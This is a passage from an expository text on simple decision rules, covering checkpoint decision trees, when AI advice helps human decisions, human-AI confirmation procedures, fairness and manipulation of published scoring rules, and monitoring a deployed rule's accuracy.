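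Both assumptions are doubtful. Soldiers actually harmed 13 people in those 78 incidents, so 78 may be too high. But Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest that soldiers could still fire warning shots at vehicles that the tree classifies as not hostile. In the reports, 733 incidents went no further than a warning shot but still caused 33 casualties. If the 975 vehicles that the tree classifies as not hostile had the same casualty rate, they would add 44 casualties, for a total of 122. The reduction would still be large, at 40%.

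The reports also can't show how many attackers the tree would have caught. Each of the seven attackers was alone, so the first question would not have cleared them. But the reports don't mention whether the attackers obeyed signals or showed other signs of a threat, and the tree clears a lone attacker who obeys until he is close enough to attack. An attacker who learns the rule can also bring a passenger so that the first question clears him. Keller and Katsikopoulos reply that one can then adapt the tree, though soldiers might not learn of the change until after an attack.

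Soldiers would also have to count the people in a moving car, perhaps at night. Keller and Katsikopoulos mention telescopic sights and infrared equipment that could help. Military officials liked the tree and invited them to write a best-practice report for the German armed forces. Before relying on the tree, soldiers could at least try it in exercises with actors, which would show how often they miscount and how quickly they decide.

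### Giving advice only when it should help

People sometimes ignore good advice and follow bad advice, and advice that contradicts their decision takes time to consider. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, therefore developed TeamRules, a system that advises a person only when the advice is likely to help that person. The person decides first. The system then either stays silent or recommends the opposite decision, giving a short "if–then" rule as the reason and the rule's past accuracy as the confidence level.

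TeamRules chooses its rules to minimise the expected loss of the person and the system together. For advice that contradicts her, this is

*p* × (loss from the system's answer) + (1 − *p*) × (loss from her answer) + α

where *p* is the probability that she accepts the advice and α is the cost of the time she spends on the disagreement. If the system stays silent, the loss is simply that of her own answer.

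Suppose every error costs 1 and the advice has probability *q* of being right. On a yes-or-no question, she is wrong whenever advice that contradicts her is right, so her expected loss without advice is *q*. With advice it is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* + α. Advice is worth giving if

*p*(2*q* − 1) > α

When α is 0.1 and the advice is 80% likely to be right, the left side is 0.3 if she accepts half of such advice, so the system should speak. If she accepts only a tenth, the left side falls to 0.06 and the system should stay silent, because the advice would mostly waste her time. It should also stay silent if she accepts 90% of the advice but the advice is only 55% likely to be right, because the left side is then 0.09.

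To estimate *p*, the system needs records of how this person decides, how confident she is and which advice she accepts. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest collecting these on practice cases where nothing is at stake. The program then starts with no rules and repeatedly adds, removes or replaces one. It mostly keeps changes that reduce the total loss, but early in the search it sometimes accepts a worse set of rules to avoid getting stuck.

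In simulations that combined real data with models of how people take advice, TeamRules added more value than the competing advisers and avoided harm when it had no useful advice to give. The usual kind of adviser, trained only to be accurate on its own, caused the largest losses. But no real people took part, and someone who notices that the system often gives no advice may start to behave differently.

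TeamRules is also less transparent than its rules. The doctor can read and check each rule she sees. But whether she sees it depends on a complex model's estimate of the right answer and a second model's prediction of how she will react, and she can check neither. A hospital could reduce this problem by letting her look up the withheld rules whenever she wants.

### Asking a second person when the first disagrees with the AI

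*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI system judge the case separately, so the person doesn't see the AI's answer. If they agree, that is the decision. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer.

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* that of the AI, and suppose their errors are independent. The final decision is right in three situations: the first person and the AI are both right, the first person is right and the second confirms it, or the AI is right and the second person confirms it. The total is

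*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah* = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

If people are right 70% of the time, this is 0.49 + 0.42*a*.

| AI alone | Hybrid confirmation tree | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 42% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 38% |
| 84.5% | 84.5% | 36% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 34% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 32% |

With an 80% AI, the procedure is more accurate than either the people or the AI. With a 90% AI, it is worse than the AI alone. To see why the turning point is at about 84.5%, consider when the procedure overrules the AI, which happens only if both people oppose it. Two people who agree are right with probability

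*h*²/(*h*² + (1 − *h*)²) = 0.49/0.58 = 84.5%

Overruling the AI does more harm than good once the AI is more reliable than two people who agree. For people who are right 80% of the time, this happens when the AI's accuracy exceeds 94.1%. The threshold is higher for more skilled people, so the procedure suits them best.

When two people work with an AI, the more accurate person should go second. If a trainee is right in 70% of cases, an AI is right in 80%, and an expert who is right in 90% settles their disagreements, the three together are right in 90.2% of cases. That is slightly better than the expert alone, and the expert has to look at only 38% of the cases.

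Real errors are not independent, because a case that misleads the AI often misleads people too. Berger and colleagues therefore tested the procedure on ten data sets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. On all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). A second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases.

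Some of these data sets also had versions, 16 in all, in which the AI explained its advice. The confirmation tree was more accurate in 11 of these comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three in which it did worse all came from fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so the second person's judgment was little better than chance.

These results come from combining answers that people had already given separately. In a working hospital, a second doctor who knows that she sees only disputed cases may decide differently. The comparison also does not show that the procedure is better than the AI alone. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the AI was right in 21 of every 34 cases. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of the 13 where it was wrong, so on average the procedure also got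 about 21 of the 34 right. Its advantage is that a person approves every decision, as law or professional ethics often requires.

The procedure is poorly suited to a rule that doctors have memorized. If the first doctor and the computer both apply the heart-disease tree, their agreement shows only that neither made a mistake in applying it. The hospital would learn more by comparing her answer with a different model's.

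### When to overrule the rule

In the same data, participants who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. In 100 decisions with 34 disagreements, they therefore kept their own answer about 24 times. They were right to overrule the AI in about 10 of those cases and wrong in about 14.

So most overrides lowered accuracy. These participants got 17 or 18 of the 34 disputed cases right. They would have got 21 right by accepting all the advice and 13 by rejecting all of it, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to justify overruling it so often. These models were complex, and people may handle short rules better, but the apartment-price experiments give little reason to expect this, because people who saw a simple model's weights were at first worse at correcting its mistakes.

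Overruling makes sense when a person knows something that the rule doesn't use and that is much more common when the rule is wrong. Suppose a tree is right for 80% of patients, or odds of 4 to 1. A doctor notices that the scan is blurred, and blurred scans occur in 30% of the cases that the tree gets wrong but only 5% of those it gets right. This divides the odds by six, to 4 to 6, so the tree now has only a 40% chance of being right. She should overrule it or, better, repeat the scan.

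Suppose she has only an uneasy feeling about a patient, which she gets in 40% of the cases the tree gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right. The feeling is informative, but it only halves the odds that the tree is right, from 4:1 to 2:1. The tree is still right in two out of three such cases, so she should follow it. In general, to justify overriding a rule with 80% accuracy, a fact has to be at least four times as common among the rule's errors as among its correct answers.

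This threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, a doctor should treat a patient as high-risk whenever the probability of illness is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. She then needs much less evidence to overrule "low risk" than to overrule "high risk". Many of her overrides will be wrong and lower her accuracy, but overriding can still prevent more harm than it causes.

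One of the Afghan reports shows how hard this judgement is under pressure. A Toyota Corolla with two people in it approached soldiers too fast and ignored several warnings. The soldiers had intelligence about a possible car bomb in a Corolla, so they opened fire and wounded two civilians, one of them a child. The checkpoint tree would have cleared the car at the first question, but a soldier with that intelligence would have been strongly tempted to overrule it. The reports included one successful attack for every 150 harmless vehicles. To make an attack more likely than not, a warning sign would have to be about 150 times as common among attackers as among other drivers, and a match with a car model is unlikely to be that strong. Soldiers can't wait until an attack is more likely than not, because a missed attack can kill many people, but acting on a weak sign would put many innocent drivers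 at risk.

A designer can spare people some of these judgements by working out the exceptions in advance. The back of the Michigan card listed two exceptions. Some patients, especially diabetics, can have dangerously low blood flow to the heart with few or none of the signs on the chart, and the chart may overestimate the risk for patients whose earlier heart tests found nothing. A doctor can recognise both groups immediately, and the designer can use past cases to check how often the rule fails for them. If it often fails for diabetics, "Is the patient diabetic?" may belong in the tree.

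## How a deployed rule fails and how to notice

Some failures appear only once a rule is in use, because the patients differ from those in past cases, people react to the rule, or staff record its cues carelessly.

### When a cue works less well in one group

The three-cue tree that classifies a patient as ill if A is positive, or if B and C both are, catches 88.4% of ill patients. Suppose A's sensitivity is 0.5 instead of 0.8 in one group, while B's and C's are still 0.7 and 0.6. The tree then catches 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 71% of the ill patients in that group, so misses rise from 11.6% to 29%. If one ill patient in ten belongs to the group, overall sensitivity drops by less than two percentage points, so the problem is hard to notice from the overall figure.

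The next table follows 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, through the tree. The specificities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 throughout.

| Exit | Patients normally | Share ill | Patients if A is weaker | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive: ill | 320 | 50% | 260 | 38% |
| B negative: healthy | 460 | 3% | 478 | 6% |
| C positive: ill | 36 | 47% | 61 | 69% |
| C negative: healthy | 184 | 6% | 201 | 14% |

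Misses are hard to count because a hospital may never re-examine the patients it sends home. But it does examine the patients at the two "ill" exits, where the problem also shows. Normally there are 9.5 ill patients at the first exit for each one at the third, but in the affected group there are only 2.4. This ratio doesn't depend on how common the illness is, so a hospital can compare it between groups with different rates of illness.

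Complex models can also make different kinds of errors for different groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes a random forest that made 4.2 false positives for every false negative among Black people, but 3.1 false negatives for every false positive among White people. The importance of particular predictors often varied by race, which may help explain the difference.

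The best remedy is a better cue for the group, or a different threshold for A. It is quicker to change an exit so that any positive cue leads to "ill". The tree then catches 94% of the group's ill patients, but false alarms rise from 22% to 50% of its healthy patients. A designer can also limit the gap in error rates while building the rule, as *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021) and *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) explain.

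But forcing error rates to be equal can do harm if the gap has another cause. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an example from diabetes screening, where miss rates differ because risk is distributed differently in the two groups. To give White and Asian patients the same miss rate of 0.7%, a clinic could screen White patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. It would then screen some White patients at fairly low risk and turn away Asian patients at higher risk.

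*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on similar grounds that unequal false-positive rates don't by themselves show that a procedure is unfair. If a score means an 80% chance of rearrest for everyone who receives it, each of those people faces a 20% risk of error, whatever the false-positive rate in their group. In the three-cue tree, by contrast, "healthy" means something different in the affected group, where 14% of patients at the last exit are ill instead of 6%. A hospital should therefore compare both the miss rates and the share of ill patients at each exit between groups.

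Equal error rates also limit what else a rule can equalise. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that if a rule has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups with different rates of illness, then

error ≥ min(*p*, 1 − *p*) × (1 − *S*/*B*)

where *p* is the overall share of ill people, *B* is the difference between the groups' rates of illness, and *S* is the difference between the shares that the rule classifies as ill. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of an equally large group are ill. If the hospital also wants to classify equal shares of both groups as ill, *S* is zero and the rule must be wrong for at least 20% of patients. The hospital could do as well by calling everyone healthy.

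### A theorem about simplicity and equity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that a large class of simple rules can always be improved in both accuracy and equity. Their theorem concerns rules that rank applicants for something desirable, such as a college place, and it assumes the following:

- An applicant's true merit depends on her features and not on her group. Two applicants with the same features are equally good.
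- The higher the merit, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the disadvantaged one, relative to its share at lower levels.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and no two sets of applicants have the same average merit by coincidence.
- A simple rule fixes some features and ignores the rest. It lumps together everyone who matches on the fixed features and gives them all their average merit as a score. Decision trees work this way.

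Efficiency is the average merit of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. By the theorem, every simple rule has an alternative that is at least as good on both measures however many people the college admits, and better on both for at least one number admitted.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the problem with a college that stops reading essays. The numbers here are invented.

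| Grades | Essay | Chance of success | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Weak | Strong | 40% | 15 | 20 |
| Weak | Weak | 10% | 15 | 50 |

The college has 50 places, and 100 applicants have strong grades. If it looks only at grades, it has to draw lots among them. The next table compares this with three alternatives.

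| Admission rule | Average chance of success | Disadvantaged share |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 75% | 30% |
| Grades, but disadvantaged applicants with strong grades and essays go first | 77% | 38% |
| Grades and essays for everyone | 90% | 20% |
| Grades only, but advantaged applicants go first | 77% | 0% |

The second rule illustrates the idea behind the proof. The ten disadvantaged applicants with strong essays are better than the average of the people the grades-only rule lumps them with, so moving them to the front raises both measures. In other cases, the improvement comes from moving advantaged applicants with below-average merit to the back. The hardest case is a rule that never lumps the two groups together. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must rank some advantaged applicant above a disadvantaged one with identical features, so it can also be improved.

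The last rule in the table illustrates their second result. Among applicants with strong grades, the average chance of success is 77% in the advantaged group and 70% in the disadvantaged group, because fewer disadvantaged applicants have strong essays. A college that cares only about success and doesn't read essays therefore has a reason to discriminate. If it read the essays, knowing an applicant's group wouldn't improve its predictions.

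### What a defender of simple rules can answer

The rule that improves on grades alone gives priority to disadvantaged applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow this because some institutions already take disadvantage into account, for example by region. Where the law forbids this priority, the college can't use the rule.

The theorem also doesn't support the complex model that a college would probably adopt instead. Reading everyone's essays raises the success rate to 90% but cuts the disadvantaged share from 30% to 20%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that in their own example, too, ranking everyone by true merit is less equitable than the simple rule at some admission rates.

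The gain may also be small and may occur only at an admission rate the college doesn't use. To find it, the college has to know the true merit of each type of applicant. With only ten past applicants of one type, an estimated success rate of 90% has a standard error of more than nine percentage points. A rule with many such exceptions could easily predict worse than the simple one.

The assumption about disadvantage is also strong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which the disadvantaged group has lower merit on average (0.174 against 0.182) but higher merit among people with the same value on the main feature. In this case, a simple rule that uses this feature and group membership can't be improved in both respects. They leave open whether the theorem extends to linear rules, but a general version covers a tally that ignores group membership, if each total is assigned the average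 merit of the people with that total.

Simple rules can also do well on other measures of fairness. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) trained trees to treat similar individuals alike. The trees did this clearly better than random forests, while being about as accurate and far smaller.

These answers limit the theorem without refuting it. A designer can't assume that a short rule is fair, and should check which strong candidates or seriously ill patients it overlooks by ignoring the cue that would identify them.

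### When people learn what to change

When a published rule uses few cues, people can see exactly what to change to get the result they want. More generally, a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. It guessed using a rule with three cues, and some participants saw the formula.

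In the researchers' model, changing a cue by *d* units costs a person *cd*²/2, so the best response to a reward of β per unit is to change the cue by β/*c*. The standard rule added 0.625 cents per outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. The estimated values of *c* were 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so the model predicts about one more call and 11 fewer texts a week.

To make a rule resistant to manipulation, Björkegren and colleagues chose the weights that would predict best after people had reacted to them. The penalty for an outgoing text fell to 0.107 cents, which gives people a reason to send only three fewer texts. In a later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), they report that publishing the formula made standard rules perform 23% worse, but resistant rules only 9.3% worse.

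Participants had a direct financial reason to cheat, which made this a hard test. It was easier in that phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so there was little accuracy to lose. Participants' reactions were also very noisy. People who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, but neither change was statistically significant. Those who didn't see it tended to change in the wrong direction. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites this experiment in arguing that the standard theory is brittle, because its stable solutions depend on everyone gaming the rule perfectly.

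Designers therefore need to find out how easily people can change each cue. In a 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues estimate this by asking people hypothetical questions. For the income rule, their model predicts an average error of $3.88 if the standard formula is public, $3.64 with a manipulation-resistant rule based on this survey, and $3.59 with one based on the experiment. The survey is thus enough to get most of the reduction in error, although neither resistant rule helped much in predicting intelligence.

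*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) extends the method to decision trees. Trees need particular care because one false answer at an early exit can settle the whole decision, while gaming a tally may require changing several cues. The exit that gives people what they want should depend on a cue that is hard to fake or easy to verify.

Officials may also game a rule on other people's behalf. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a Colombian poverty score from 0 to 100. Urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance. After local officials learned the formula in 1997, far more families scored at or just below 47 points than just above. Household surveys that had no effect on benefits showed no such gap.

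In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the fraud. Camacho and Conover also looked for places where unusually many families gave almost identical answers in the same month, and found that 97% of these families had scores below the cutoff. The drop at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. The Colombian score was manipulated even though it used many cues, so a long formula does not prevent manipulation once people know it.

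People may also misreport a cue without changing their behaviour. In *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Indonesia's government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to a census that determined eligibility for aid. Six months later, households in the affected provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, but television sales hadn't changed and the effect on reporting later faded. Spot checks address this kind of gaming better than new weights do.

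Keeping the rule secret isn't a good alternative for the advice discussed here, since people can't follow or check a rule they haven't seen.

### Thresholds, missing cues and misplaced trust

A threshold can lead to different decisions for patients who are almost the same. Suppose a tree treats oxygen saturation below 90% as a warning sign, and the device's errors have a standard deviation of two points. A patient whose true value is 91% will get a reading below 90% about 31% of the time. The hospital can measure a sample of patients twice and count how often the decision changes. If it changes often, doctors should repeat any reading close to the threshold.

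Missing cues can change a rule unintentionally. If nobody has tested B and the doctor treats the blank as negative, the three-cue tree becomes "A alone", which catches 80% of ill patients. If she skips to C, it becomes "A or C" and catches 92%, with more false alarms. The designer should specify in the rule how to handle a blank. A sudden change in how often a cue is blank or positive may mean a new form or computer system is recording it differently.

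A yes-or-no answer also hides how likely it is to be wrong. In the three-cue tree, 3% of patients classified as "healthy" at the second question are ill, compared with 6% of those classified as "healthy" at the third. The difference matters if doctors give both groups the same advice but keep readmitting patients from the group classified at the third question. Printing the percentage next to each exit restores some of this information without making the tree harder to follow.

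The same percentages become wrong when people use the tree on a different population. In a hospital where 20% of patients are ill, about half of the patients the tree classifies as ill are ill. In a general practice where 2% are ill, only about one in 13 would be, even if every cue worked just as well. An early sign is that the share of patients leaving at each exit differs from the share in the original data. The card should say which patients the designer tested the rule on, and a new clinic should test the rule on its own cases before using it.

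Because a short rule is easy to understand, people may think it is more accurate than it is. A hospital can look for misplaced trust by checking whether doctors still overrule the tree when a scan is blurred. It can also print the error rate on the card, for example "misses about 12 in every 100 ill patients".

### A monitoring plan

For each exit, the hospital should record how many patients reach it, how many of them turn out to be ill, and how often and why doctors overrule the answer. It should keep these records separately for each important group, and track how often each cue is positive or missing.

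To count misses, the hospital has to follow up patients whom the tree classified as healthy. If it can't follow all of them, it can follow a random sample from each "healthy" exit. If it samples one patient in four, each miss it finds stands for about four. The hospital should record the diagnosis at the time as well as what happens later, because successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

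Suppose the hospital wants to know if the tree's sensitivity has fallen from 88.4% to 80%. A test against a fixed value is enough. *Defining Acute Traumatic Encephalopathy* describes a study that uses this kind of test to plan the evaluation of a blood test for brain injury. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of ill patients needed is about

[1.645 × √(0.884 × 0.116) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.884 − 0.8)² = 106

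If 20% of patients are ill, the hospital would need to follow up about 530 patients to find 106 who are ill. It could set the alarm at 18 misses among those 106. By exact calculation, the chance of reaching 18 is 6% if nothing has changed and about 81% if sensitivity has fallen to 80%. If the hospital follows up only a sample of the "healthy" patients, it needs more cases.

At 100 patients a month, the check takes a little over five months. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, it would take more than four years. A larger fall, to 71%, can be detected with about 30 ill patients, but even that takes 15 months in such a group. Small groups therefore need data from several hospitals. The ratio of ill patients at the two "ill" exits can also serve as an earlier warning.

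Estimating sensitivity precisely takes more patients than detecting a large fall in it. According to *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a 95% confidence interval ten points wide requires 158 ill patients if the expected sensitivity is 90%. Comparing two groups also takes more patients, because both sensitivities are uncertain. Telling 88.4% from 80% takes about 233 ill patients in each group, using the formula with which *Evaluation of microcapillary culture method for the isolation of Leishmania aethiopica parasites* compares two laboratory methods.

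Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 6% chance of a false alarm, ten checks on separate batches of patients have a 48% chance of producing at least one. The hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to each result.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A cue is suddenly positive or missing much more or less often | Check the forms, equipment and software before changing the rule |
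| Misses reach the alarm level in one batch | Look for a cause and check a second batch |
| Misses reach it again, and one cue has become less accurate | Replace that cue or change its threshold, then retest the whole tree |
| Several cues have become less accurate | Rebuild the tree from recent cases |
| One group still has too many misses after refitting | Try a separate tree for that group, then a model with more cues |
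| A complex model running in the background beats the refitted tree by more than the agreed margin in two periods in a row | Move to a points score if it closes the gap, and otherwise to the complex model |
| People are faking the deciding cue, or the rule has contributed to serious harm | Suspend the rule and return to the previous procedure |

The agreed margin should reflect what the tree saves, such as invasive tests or time in an emergency. The hospital should set it before seeing the results, since people who have learned a rule and like using it may otherwise find reasons to keep it.
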